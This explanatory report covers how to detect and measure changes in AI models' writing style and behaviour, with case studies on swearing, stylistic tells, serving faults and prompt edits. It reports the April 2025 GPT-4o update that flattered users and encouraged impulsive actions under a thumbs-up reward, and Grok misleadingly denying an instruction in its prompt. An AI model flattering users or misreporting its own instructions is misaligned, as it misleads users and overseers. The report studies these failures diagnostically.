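In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) looked for features of grammar and wording that earlier research links to difficult reading. They collected text from 120 casual conversations, 45 coding sessions in which models searched for bugs in real projects, and 980 school essays. The text came from 14 models, including Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5. Another Claude model, Sonnet 4.6, played the user in the conversations and coding sessions.

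They used seven measures, two of which concern rare word sequences. The examples below come from Claude models in their study.

| Feature | Example |
|---|---|
| Noun used as a verb | "calendar it" |
| Inanimate subject with a verb that normally takes a person or animal | "the worksheet hoped to teach" |
| Three or more nouns in a row | "horror movie soundtrack generator" |
| Relative clause without "that" | "policy you are considering" |
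| Long distance between related words | "guitar" and its verb "teaches", nine words apart |
| Rare word sequences (two measures) | "verified red", said of a test |

Most of these are acceptable English, and some are ordinary, so the study depends on how often they occur. Compared with human writing, all nine larger models used more rare word sequences and more inanimate subjects with verbs such as "hope" or "forget". Most also had longer distances between related words, more stacked nouns and, in conversation, more relative clauses without "that". The human texts were a rough match, however, because the researchers compared chats with film and television subtitles, and coding sessions with posts on the question-and-answer site StackExchange.

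To separate style from content, they also used a translation program to translate each sentence into Japanese and back. This usually preserves the meaning but replaces unusual wording with common wording, so if a feature becomes rarer, the model could have avoided it. For almost all of the larger models, rare word sequences became less frequent in all three kinds of text. The same was largely true of nouns used as verbs, inanimate subjects and relative clauses without "that". Clauses with "that" became more common, which suggests that the models had been leaving out an optional word.

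Translation tends to make any text plainer, which could explain part of this result. But the same program also translated the text of the two small Llama models, and that text changed much less. Translation alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, unless Llama's text was already so plain that there was little left to simplify.

These results give some support to the users who complain about Claudish, but Clark and colleagues did not count "load-bearing" or any other particular Claudish word, and they did not ask people to read the texts and answer questions about them. The 14 models in the study include no Claude model older than Sonnet 5, so the study can't show whether the style appeared after Opus 4.6. Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons, which fits Kernion's remarks.

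The dense style isn't unique to Claude. The nine larger models include three GPT-5.6 models from OpenAI and two from Chinese companies, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. Training for mathematics and code can explain a tendency they all share more easily than Claude's constitution can, since every major developer does such training. Imitation could also contribute. cmart thinks a later Kimi model sounds like Claude and attributes this to training on Claude's output.

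### Whether training for mathematics and code is the cause

Clark and colleagues propose that such training rewards correct answers whether or not a person can follow them, and that shorter phrasing has an advantage when the model can use only a limited amount of text. They think this advantage is more likely to come from automatically checked tasks than from human feedback, which tends to reward longer answers.

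The best evidence from existing models is in the Olmo 3 family. The rare word sequences that translation removed were least common in the base model, more common in the version trained to follow instructions, and most common in Olmo Think, the version trained to reason. The effects in Olmo Think were as large as those in much bigger commercial models. But Olmo Think had learned from example answers written by other models, so it could have copied the style from them. A fault in the researchers' software also gave it a different system prompt.

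They therefore tested part of the mechanism directly. They used reinforcement learning to train a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. Most of the sentences had a longer and a shorter version with the same meaning, for example with or without "that", and both counted as correct. The researchers varied a penalty for length and ran the training with and without a penalty for drifting from the original model.

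Without the drift penalty or the length penalty, the model's preference depended on the random seed, and the share of short versions ranged from 0% to 100%. With any length penalty, every run settled almost entirely on the short version. When the researchers restored the drift penalty, the preference for short versions grew more gradually as they raised the length penalty, roughly as the formula for β predicts.

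The habit also spread to phrases outside the training data. The model became more likely to drop "that" after "sure" and in "so that". The researchers tested four unrelated kinds of construction, and only one shifted towards the shorter form. The model favoured phrases like "the project's owner" over "the owner of the project" more than before, but only without the drift penalty.

This is good evidence that a length penalty can change grammar without anyone asking for terse prose, but much weaker evidence about Claude. The model studied did no mathematics or coding, and it learned to leave out small words, which is very different from describing a function as load-bearing. Anthropic has not disclosed whether it penalised length when it trained the Claude 5 models.

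A decisive experiment would be to train copies of one larger model on mathematics and code, with and without a length penalty, and with and without a reward for explanations that another model can use. If only the length penalty made the model's answers to people denser, that would favour Clark and colleagues' explanation. If the reward made them denser even without a length penalty, that would favour Kernion's. Both could easily be right, since Kernion also blames the emphasis on mathematics and code, and a length penalty would add the pressure to be brief that his account leaves out.

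Neither explanation works for "genuinely". The word usually adds length and little information, so pressure for density should make it rarer. Yet the conversations Clark and colleagues quote include "Genuinely unsolicited advice" from Sonnet 5 and a sentence with "honestly" from Fable 5. Dense prose and words like "genuinely" can therefore occur in the same models, and they probably have different causes. For instance, rewards for sounding sincere in conversation could preserve "genuinely" while rewards for solving technical problems make the rest of the prose denser.

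### The sleep advice

Sam McAllister, who works at Anthropic, called the sleep advice a "bit of a character tic" in a post on X. He said the company was aware of it and hoped to fix it in future models, but he didn't identify a cause. Anthropic did not immediately answer Quiroz-Gutierrez's questions about the habit.

Outside experts suggested several causes to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Jan Liphardt, a bioengineering professor at Stanford, thought that Claude was repeating what people write in similar situations, because it was trained on a great deal of text about humans' need for sleep. This explains the phrase but not how often Claude uses it, since other companies' models were presumably trained on many of the same books. Leo Derikiants, who co-founded an AI research lab, suggested a hidden system prompt. He also suggested that Claude might start to wrap up when a conversation nearly fills its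 context window, the amount of text it can process at once.

Some users suspected that Claude's advice to rest was a deliberate feature to protect their wellbeing or save computing power. Quiroz-Gutierrez considers this unlikely because Claude has no information about how much a person uses it. However, Claude has access to the current conversation, and a long one might prompt the advice. The constitution could also contribute, since "wellbeing" is among the 50 words that stand out in it. A model trained to protect users' wellbeing might suggest rest too readily, but nobody has reported evidence for this.

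Claude gave the advice at 8:30 in the morning, which suggests that it is responding to something other than the actual time. To help narrow down the cause, a researcher could change one thing at a time, cutting the same conversation to different lengths, adding different times of day, and running each version with and without Anthropic's system prompt. If the advice became more common only as the context window filled up, Derikiants's last suggestion would be much more plausible. If it depended mainly on tired or emotional messages from the user, that would point to something Claude had learned about how to treat people.

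## Noticing and measuring a change in style

Complaints like those about Claude's sleep advice don't establish how often a pattern occurs. To measure its rate and whether that rate has changed, a developer has to define the pattern, count it in a known set of responses, and repeat the count with an earlier version of the model. A habit that affects 1% of responses takes about a thousand responses per version to measure. One that affects 0.01% can take more than 100,000, far more than most tests include, so users may notice it before the developer does.

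### Two kinds of incidence

Wu and colleagues recommend two measures, each calculated separately for every model, language and kind of task. Incidence is the share of responses that contain the pattern at least once. For N responses,

I = (1/N) Σ h(i)

where h(i) is 1 if the pattern occurs in response i and 0 if it doesn't. Contextually unwarranted incidence also requires someone to judge the context:

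U = (1/N) Σ h(i) a(i)

Here a(i) is 1 if at least one occurrence in response i is unnecessary or inappropriate, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an old model uses "ballast" in 60 of 10,000 responses, and 45 of these are about ships. Then I is 0.6% and U is 0.15%. If the new model uses the word in 90 of 10,000 responses, 45 of them about ships, I rises by half to 0.9%, but U triples to 0.45%. Annotators only have to read the 150 responses that contain the word. They need examples of both appropriate and inappropriate use. Wu and colleagues advise researchers to report how often the annotators agree.

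Incidence counts a response once, however often it repeats the pattern. Counting every occurrence can give a very different impression. In *Inkling 2 Small* (2026), Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, searched 2,655 attempts at benchmark tasks by a Thinking Machines model for the word "fuck". The model wrote it 316 times, but 241 of those came from two attempts, one of which included a novel-length reply that kept returning to the same points. Excluding those two attempts cuts the total by 76% but barely changes the incidence, which falls from 1.9% to 1.8%.

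The count also depends on the search rules. Vals counted variants such as "fucking" but excluded the programming language Brainfuck and a gene called FucK. A search for "goblin" needs similar rules for plurals, quotations and mentions of video games.

### Making the comparison fair

If users start to ask more questions about shipping, "ballast" will become more common in the answers even if the model stays the same. A developer can rule this out by giving both versions of the model the same prompts, with the same system prompt and settings. Wu and colleagues also recommend recording the exact model identifier and the time, in case the model changes while its name stays the same. Ten answers to the same prompt are not independent, so the uncertainty should depend mainly on the number of prompts.

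Comparisons also need to adjust for answer length. Suppose a model uses a word once per 10,000 words on average. About 2.0% of its 200-word answers will contain the word. If an update doubles the length of the answers, that share rises to 3.9%, even though the model uses the word at the same rate. Reporting occurrences per thousand words alongside the share of answers containing the word shows whether the rate has changed.

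Comparing two versions of a model can show that a habit grew, but showing whether the model uses the pattern more than people do requires a comparison with human writing. That writing has to serve a similar purpose, and it can have quirks of its own. The Economist's *How to spot AI writing* (2026) describes a study in which four companies' models wrote versions of the magazine's articles from summaries. The magazine has a strong house style, so a word that seemed typical of AI might just have been one that its editors avoid. To check, the researchers also compared the AI text with journalism from CNN, *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*.

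A developer who doesn't know which words to look for can compare all of them, but some will seem to have changed by chance. If the developer compares 10,000 words in two identical versions, about 13 will appear to have risen by more than three times the standard error, which is the typical size of a difference due to chance. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend finding candidate words in one sample and testing them in another. Each of the 13 has about one chance in 740 of passing again. The second sample also gives a better estimate for words that really did change, because chance tends to exaggerate the increases that stand out in the first. Juzek and Ward took a similar precaution with "delve" when they checked words from recent abstracts against ChatGPT's own writing.

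### How many responses a rare word needs

To match the 175% rise in OpenAI's first count of "goblin", suppose that the word went from 1 to 2.75 in 10,000 responses, and that a developer wants the difference to be three standard errors. With n responses from each version, the standard error is

√((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/n) ≈ √(0.000375/n)

where p₁ = 0.0001 and p₂ = 0.000275. The difference between the two rates is 0.000175. Setting it equal to three standard errors and solving for n gives

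n = 9 × 0.000375 / 0.000175² ≈ 110,000

The developer therefore needs about 110,000 responses from each version. About 11 of the old version's responses and 30 of the new version's would contain the word. Even with samples this large, the measured difference would fall short of three standard errors about half the time. For an 80% chance of reaching three standard errors, the developer would need about 180,000 responses from each version. If the word had instead risen from 1% to 2.75% of responses, about 1,080 from each version would be enough for an expected difference of three standard errors.

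A test set of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly miss the rarer habit. There is a 76% chance that the new version would never use the word. But if a million people each read 600 responses a month and complained when they saw the word three times, about 34 would complain in a month at the old rate and about 660 at the new rate. A 2.75-fold increase in the word's use would therefore produce a 19-fold increase in complaints. If the uses clustered, as mentions of goblins did under the Nerdy personality, the same average rate would produce even more complaints.

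Complaints can reveal even a small change in style, but they are a poor measure of its size. A developer can get enough responses to measure it by searching real conversations, but the two versions of the model will have answered different prompts. One solution is to find suspicious words in real conversations, then give both versions the same large set of prompts to confirm the change.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

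In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's checks missed this behavior even though it was common. A larger sample would not have helped much, because none of its pre-launch tests measured sycophancy.

The update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

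To see how an extra signal could do this, suppose a user describes a bad business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.4 on predicted thumbs feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.8. If the thumbs signal makes up 10% of the total, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.76 to 0.71. At 30%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.73 to 0.68, so training favours flattery even though the frank answer still has the higher primary reward.

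OpenAI did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, a test that would show how much that signal contributed. It said that memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of prompts. The results generally looked good across mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model. Judging by their thumbs ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how they used ChatGPT, these users seemed to like it. But OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn a thumbs-up. If users give a thumbs-up to flattery, the same bias affects both the training and the test, so good ratings were weak evidence that nothing had gone wrong.

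The expert testers who felt that the model was slightly off were doing "vibe checks", OpenAI's term for spending time talking to each new model. Some were concerned about the change in tone and style, but sycophancy was not an explicit part of their task. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made this research part of the launch process. It chose to go with the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, which it later called "the wrong call".

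OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, the company had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to treat problems with personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was an indirect measure or a tester's judgement. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users try certain models early, and announce even subtle updates.

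Other companies also test for sycophancy. Wu and colleagues cite an audit in which Anthropic ran about 4,000 automated investigations per model and scored each model from 1 to 10, where lower means less sycophantic. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and Opus 5 averaged 1.77. Developers can use these scores to track a known problem from version to version, but the scores don't measure what share of ordinary conversations are sycophantic.

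However, a test for sycophancy will not detect a model's habit of mentioning goblins. OpenAI announced its new checks in May 2025, but the goblin investigation half a year later began only after users complained and a researcher happened to notice two odd words. OpenAI had already acknowledged this limit when it wrote that real-world use helps it spot changes in tone or style.

### The reports that ChatGPT swears

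In August 2026 users began to complain that ChatGPT swore at them unprompted. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has suddenly started dropping a lot more f-bombs lately* describes a chat about an anime series. ChatGPT used the f-word to describe a character's actions, although the writer had said nothing stronger than "God damn". The writer's colleagues had noticed the same thing, and a search turned up two Reddit threads about it.

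TechRadar suspected that ChatGPT was swearing because of a change to OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that describes how the company's models should behave. Вильтовский reports in *ChatGPT начал ругаться матом* ("ChatGPT has started swearing") that OpenAI had updated the document that week. It tells models to avoid profanity by default but lets the context override this, so the casual tone of a chat could be enough to prompt swearing. Some Reddit users did say that ChatGPT was copying their style, but another said that this could not be the reason because they never swore.

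The timing is also a problem for this explanation. Khaberni's *ChatGPT بات أكثر استخدامًا للألفاظ النابية.. مستخدمون يلاحظون تغيرًا مفاجئًا* (2026), a Jordanian news report from 18 August, dates the complaints to the previous two weeks, so some probably came before the update to the document. Hi-News.ru's *ChatGPT внезапно начал материться. Что с ним произошло?* (2026) notes that the swearing coincided with free users' move to a new model, GPT-5.6 Luna, but OpenAI had not confirmed a connection. Nobody has published a rate for ChatGPT before and after the change, so the size of the increase is unclear.

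### What Vals measured

The best count of swearing comes from *Who Else Gives a F\*ck?* (2026), for which Vals AI searched 200,353 attempts at benchmark tasks by 102 models. The search covered the models' messages and their reasoning, the working notes a model produces before it acts or answers. Only 14 models used any swear word on Vals's list. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro swore in 8.2% of its attempts, and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small in 4.8%. Ten of the other 12 swore in 0.5% or less.

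All 14 models that swore came out on or after 16 July 2026. The 44 older models never swore, but 23 of them produced too little reasoning for this to mean much. The other 21 didn't swear in 38,080 attempts. At a rate of 0.1%, Vals should have found about 38 cases, so these 21 models as a group clearly swore less often than that.

The evidence about any single older model is weaker. The 21 older models averaged about 1,800 attempts each, and a model that never swears in that many attempts could still have a true rate of up to about 0.17%. Four of the 14 models that did swear had lower rates than that. Newer models also wrote far more text, which gave them more chances to swear. 16 July is therefore a less sharp boundary than it looks. TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026) mentions a bug report from December 2025 in which a Claude model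 swore at a broken coding challenge.

Comparing two versions on the same tasks avoids some of these problems. On the benchmark Terminal-Bench 4, MiMo V2.6 Pro swore in 19 of 198 attempts, and its predecessor V2.5 Pro swore in none of 198. If the two were equally likely to swear and the attempts were independent, the chance that all 19 cases would come from the newer model would be about 1 in 500,000. This is good evidence that Xiaomi's model changed between versions.

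The overall percentages depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Half of MiMo V2.6 Pro's swearing came from ProgramBench, where a model must rebuild a program without seeing its code. Without that benchmark, the rate would drop from 8.2% to 4.4%. A model that Vals tested mostly on short legal questions would look much more polite than one it tested on ProgramBench, even if both behaved identically on the same task.

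Task difficulty also complicates the link between swearing and failure. TechSpot reports that attempts with swearing succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 39% for all attempts. In its earlier study of Inkling 2 Small, Vals AI wrote that swearing "doesn't predict failure", because about 75% of all graded attempts failed. But 46 of the 48 graded attempts with swearing (96%) failed. Long and difficult tasks could easily explain the gap, since the model never swore in attempts of fewer than 100 steps. To find out whether swearing itself is a warning sign, Vals could compare attempts with and without swearing by the same model at the same task.

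The Economist's *LLMs are developing filthy mouths* (2026) suggests that harder tasks may have caused the increase. According to TechSpot, this is the working theory of Connor Frank, who wrote the Vals reports. He thinks companies now train models on harder problems, so the models get stuck more often during training and fall back on the language of frustrated people, which is common in pretraining text. He also says he doesn't fully understand the cause. The difficulty of the training tasks might explain why only one of Xiaomi's two models swore during the tests, which the difficulty of the test tasks can't explain.

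The company Fireworks made Ember-1 by training Moonshot's Kimi K3 to use about 40% fewer reasoning tokens. Ember-1 swore in 1.8% of its attempts, compared with 0.5% for K3. The two models may have attempted different mixes of tasks, but the result suggests that further training can increase swearing even when its only purpose is to shorten the reasoning.

These findings don't explain what happened to ChatGPT, because no OpenAI model is among the 14 and most of the swearing Vals found was in reasoning that users rarely see. Only Inkling 2 Small used the word "fuck" in a message in any graded attempt. Giving the ChatGPT models from before and after August the same ordinary prompts, and counting the swearing in their answers, would address the complaints directly.

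### Graphite's comparison of model versions

*AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a much broader comparison of writing styles by the marketing agency Graphite, compares 10,000 human articles from before ChatGPT with articles that nine models wrote on the same topics. Сизов (2026), in *Opus 5.5 любить повторювати користувачам «це важливо»* ("Opus 5.5 likes to tell users 'this matters'"), explains that the models worked from summaries of the human articles. The study found nearly 13,000 "tells", which are words, phrases or sentence patterns that a model uses at least twice as often as people do, after adjusting for the amount of text.

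An update, Graphite's *AI Tells: Opus 5.5 Update* (2026), added Anthropic's new model and covered 9,974 topics. Franzen gives most of the underlying figures:

| Measure | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence from human word use | 0.064 | 0.052 |
| Number of tells | 2,666 | 2,548 |
| Em dashes per 1,000 words | 2.92 | 0.015 |
| Mannered prose, 0 to 100 (human articles: 6.65) | 16.75 | 10.57 |

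The divergence compares how often two collections of text use each single word, and is zero if all the frequencies match. It fell by 19% between the two Claude models, while the number of tells fell by only 4%. The results can differ because common words dominate the divergence, whereas every tell counts equally. The divergence also could not detect goblins, because a word that appears once in millions of words hardly affects it.

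OpenAI's models moved slightly the other way, from 0.101 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.109 for GPT-6 Astra. Only 45% of the tells found in the two OpenAI models appeared in both. Between the Claude models, "can help you" became eight times as common, while "is genuinely" became 26 times rarer. The drop in "is genuinely" supports users who found "genuinely" conspicuous in earlier Claude models, and suggests that Anthropic has since reduced the habit, at least in articles. Druck told Franzen that he suspects developers target well-known tells, but the study can't show which training decisions caused the changes.

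The matched topics and large samples make this a useful study, and Graphite has published its data. But Dellinger (2026), in *'This Matters'*, advises some caution because Graphite is a marketing company. The study's design also has weaknesses. It used one prompt for every model, so the results may depend on that prompt's wording. The human articles are several years old, and a person who reported a story has details that a summary leaves out. Graphite also used Claude Opus 5 to score mannered prose, so the model was scoring its own writing and its successor's.

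The study's biggest limitation is that it covers only articles, in which Graphite found that Opus 5 used em dashes about as often as people do. IT之家's *AI写作特征减少* ("Signs of AI writing decline", 2026) reports that Arena counted em dashes in replies from its chat comparisons and found 15.2 per 1,000 words for Opus 5, five times the rate in the articles, and 0.8 for Opus 5.5. Both counts show a steep fall, but someone who read only the articles would conclude that Opus 5 didn't overuse em dashes.

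### Letting software find the differences

A developer can automate part of this work with a fixed list of known tics. Wu and colleagues mention the Slop Score from EQ-Bench, a set of writing tests. The score gives published weights to overused words, contrasts and three-word sequences. Such a score is easy to compute and repeat, but it becomes outdated as habits change, so a model could do well on an old list and still have plenty of new habits. Druck found that GPT-6 Astra used well-known tells such as "delve" 29% less often than human writers but still had about 3,700 tells.

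Graphite's software avoids this problem by counting every word and phrase above a minimum frequency. It also counts patterns with gaps, such as "why _ matters", which appears in Opus 5.5's articles 92 times as often as in human ones. It can't detect a theme, such as the sea, that the model expresses in different words each time.

To find themes, a developer can use a language model to describe the differences:

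1. Give both versions the same prompts and collect the answers.
2. Show a language model some answers from each version and ask for possible differences, such as "version B compares problems to small animals".
3. Take new pairs of answers, hide which version wrote each one, and ask a judge which answer fits the description better.
4. Check how often the judge's choice is the version that the description predicts.

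If the description is useless, the judge should pick the predicted version about half the time. With 400 pairs, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so 60% would be strong evidence of a real difference. The judge can be another language model, but people should check some of its decisions, because a model may not detect a habit it shares.

Software can also search for prompts that bring out differences between models. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a model to choose between principles, and used them to compare models from four developers. They were comparing values, but a developer could generate prompts for style in the same way, for instance by asking for explanations of technical faults in many tones. A habit would appear more often on prompts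 chosen because they reveal it than in ordinary use, so the developer would still need a separate, representative sample to estimate how common it is.

A language model asked to describe a change in style is poor at catching rare words, because it can only describe the answers it is given. If it is given 50 answers from a version that mentions goblins in 2.75 of every 10,000, there is about a 1.4% chance that any of them mentions a goblin. A plain word count over hundreds of thousands of answers is more likely to find habits that rare.

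## Ruling out system prompts and serving faults

A sudden change in a model's writing can come from an edited system prompt or a serving fault (an error in the systems that run the model) rather than from training. A developer can test for both much faster than it can repeat a stretch of training, so it makes sense to rule them out first. In four of the five incidents below, the company traced the problem to a prompt, a serving fault or the software around the model, and in the fifth, the company replaced the model.

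### The order of checks

Suppose that "ballast" used to appear in 0.1% of a chatbot's answers and now appears in 3%. The developer can run five checks:

1. Run the current weights (the model's trained parameters) without the system prompt.
2. Give the current system prompt to the previous weights.
3. Send the same request to the current weights on different hardware.
4. Fix the sampling settings, such as the temperature, and repeat the requests.
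5. Compare the date when the oddity began with a log of everything the company changed.

If the rate falls back to 0.1% without the prompt, the prompt contributes to the habit, but training may still have created it. Mentions of goblins fell when OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, even though its audit had found a training reward that favoured them. Testing the previous weights with the current prompt helps settle this. If they also reach 3%, the new training isn't needed to explain the rise. If they stay at 0.1%, the habit depends on both the new prompt and the new weights. A prompt can also hide a habit, as OpenAI's Codex instruction about creatures was meant to do, so removing the prompt may make a word more common.

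A trained quirk should appear on every machine that runs the weights correctly. Two correct machines will often write different answers because the software samples tokens at random, so comparing their next-token probabilities on the same text is a better test. Rounding causes small differences, but a large difference suggests a fault.

Temperature changes how often unlikely words come up. If one token is r times less likely than another at temperature 1, it is r^(1/T) times less likely at temperature T. For example, a token that is 1,000 times less likely than the leading one at temperature 1 is only 100 times less likely at 1.5. Outsiders can't always set the temperature to check its effect. When Xiaomi's models reason before answering, the company ignores the temperature a user sends and applies its own default.

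The log is often the quickest place to look, provided it includes prompt edits and routine server changes as well as model releases. But a change in the log is only a possible cause, because companies often change several things on the same day.

### Servers that compute the wrong words

On 20 February 2024 ChatGPT began to write nonsensical sequences of words. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) attributes this to an optimisation released that day. The programs that carry out the model's calculations gave incorrect results in certain configurations of GPUs, the chips that run it. The model represents tokens as numbers, and these errors led it to choose slightly wrong ones. A very high temperature or damaged weights could produce similar text.

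OpenAI does not describe the test that identified the fault, but the fault's dependence on the GPU configuration is strong evidence against a training problem. At 11:40 pm, the company announced that it was investigating. Seven minutes later it said it had identified the issue, and it reported normal operation about seven and a half hours after the first notice. Engineers presumably started work before that notice, so the diagnosis took longer than seven minutes but less than a day.

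Anthropic needed much longer in 2025, when the faults affected only some of its users. In early August, people began to report worse answers from Claude, but the company couldn't distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback and didn't investigate until late in the month. It published its findings in *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured its servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. An optimisation meant to speed up the software occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear in that context. Some English answers had a Thai or Chinese word in the middle, which a user might have taken for a habit learned from multilingual text, and some code had obvious syntax errors.

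The stray characters appeared in output from Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, but only on Anthropic's own service, not when customers used Claude through Amazon or Google. If the models' weights had caused the problem, it would have appeared on those platforms too. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September, eight days after introducing it, and added a test for unexpected characters to its release process.

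#### Why Anthropic's faults were hard to find

A routing fault that began on 5 August sent some requests for Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations. At first it affected 0.8% of the model's requests, but on 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. A user whose request was misrouted was likely to reach the same wrong server with the next message. Some people therefore got one bad answer after another while others noticed nothing, so their reports seemed to contradict each other.

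An overall test score detects a fault like this poorly. Suppose the model fails 10% of test tasks on the right servers and 20% on the wrong ones. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall failure rate rises from 10% to 10.08%. The developer would need about 2.5 million answers from before the change and as many after it to expect a difference of three standard errors. Testing the two kinds of server separately would require only about 225 answers from each.

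Anthropic's usual evaluations missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. It deployed a fix for the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began.

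The most difficult fault to reproduce was in the compiler, which translates engineers' code into instructions for a chip. Claude's models calculate token probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the TPU compiler converted some operations to 32-bit to make them faster. Different parts of the calculation could then rank different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token was sometimes dropped. Anthropic had noticed this in December 2024 and added a workaround.

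In late August 2025 its engineers fixed the mismatch in precision and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a deeper bug. The bug was in the approximate method the servers used to find the most probable tokens quickly. The method was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely tokens, but for some batch sizes (the number of requests processed together) and model configurations, it returned completely wrong results.

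A serving fault that drops the most probable token can make an unlikely word much more common. If the best next word has a probability of 95% and "ballast" has 1%, dropping the best word raises the probability of "ballast" to 20%. But the word that benefits would differ from sentence to sentence, so this kind of fault should produce scattered odd choices rather than repeated use of one word.

The fault came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The clearest test was a short program that produced the error on TPUs but correct results on ordinary processors. Anthropic reversed the change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September, about nine days after releasing it. Reports about Opus 3 fitted the same fault, so Anthropic reversed the change for that model on 12 September. It never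 reproduced the problem on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too, as a precaution.

### A new instruction in Grok's prompt

Serving faults tend to damage text in ways that have little to do with its meaning. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers questions on the social network X, behaved differently on 14 May 2025. Its answers were readable, but for a few hours they kept bringing up "white genocide", a false claim about South Africa, in unrelated conversations. *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (404 Media, 2025) includes an example in which a baseball podcast had asked about a player's statistics.

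Grok gave a misleading answer when asked for an explanation. eWeek quotes an exchange reported by CNBC in which the chatbot denied that anyone had programmed it to promote such ideas. A model may not acknowledge an instruction that is in its prompt.

xAI published its explanation on Thursday night, less than two days after the trouble began. In the statement, which Gizmodo quotes, the company wrote that "an unauthorized modification was made to the Grok response bot's prompt on X" at about 3:15 on Wednesday morning. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) adds that someone had got around the company's review process for prompt changes, and that xAI had reversed the edit.

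The decisive evidence was therefore the record of a prompt change just before the outburst. xAI did not report a side-by-side test of the two prompts with the same weights, which would have been stronger evidence, but the timing and the responses' focus on a single subject fit a prompt edit very well. Grok also produced responses questioning the Holocaust's death toll around that time, and The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not clarified whether the same edit was responsible.

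A model's output can draw on its training as well as its prompt. In July 2025 Grok produced another series of offensive answers, and xAI removed a directive from its system prompt. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that he was not surprised, because developers initially train such models on unfiltered online data. Grok may have learned the offensive material in training, and the prompt may have determined when that material appeared.

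### Three product changes in Claude Code

In early March 2026 Anthropic began investigating complaints that Claude had become forgetful and repetitive and was making odd choices of tools, which together looked like a general decline in the model. The company quickly confirmed that its API, the interface through which other programs use Claude, was unaffected. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in Claude Code and related products.

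On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, the setting that controls how long the model thinks before it acts. Internal tests showed only a slight loss of ability and much shorter waits. Users objected, and the company restored the higher setting on 7 April. A model can therefore seem to have changed because the product gives it less time to think.

The repetition came from a bug introduced on 26 March. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation as a record of why it took each step. To save costs, Anthropic decided to delete old reasoning once if a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but the bug kept deleting it at every turn after that. Without that record, the model continued to work but repeated itself and made strange decisions.

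Comparing a fresh session with one left idle for an hour should have isolated this bug. But an internal experiment made it harder to reproduce, and a separate change to how the product displayed reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic missed it even when testing the version that customers used. The company took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April, 15 days after introducing it.

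A system prompt change caused the remaining complaints. Anthropic considered its new model, Opus 4.7, too wordy, so it added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless a task needed more. Anthropic had tested the change internally for several weeks and found no harm. The instruction went live on 16 April, the same day as Opus 4.7, so comparing dates could not have shown whether the prompt or the new weights caused the complaints.

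Anthropic settled the question by removing lines from the prompt and measuring the effect of each. It ran a broader set of evaluations than it had used before the launch, and one showed that the length limits lowered performance by 3% for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. Because the older model showed the same drop, the new training could not be the main cause. Anthropic removed the limits on 20 April, four days after adding them, though by then it had been investigating complaints for more than six weeks.

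### Repeated tool calls in Xiaomi's MiMo

When used as an agent, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro sometimes repeated a tool call, such as a request to open the same file again. The problem could plausibly have come from either the model or the software around it. Xiaomi released the model on 22 September 2026, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.6 models after scaling reinforcement learning* (2026). It explained its investigation in a post on 27 September, *Diagnosing and mitigating tool-call repetition in MiMo-V2.6*.

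According to Wu and colleagues, Xiaomi counted a repetition when one response contained two calls with the same tool name and arguments, after standardising their format. It did not count calls repeated in a later response or calls with slightly different arguments. The repetition rate varied with the agent framework, the software that carries out the model's tool calls and returns the results. This could be due to a fault in the frameworks, or to a weakness in the model that shows up more in some frameworks than in others.

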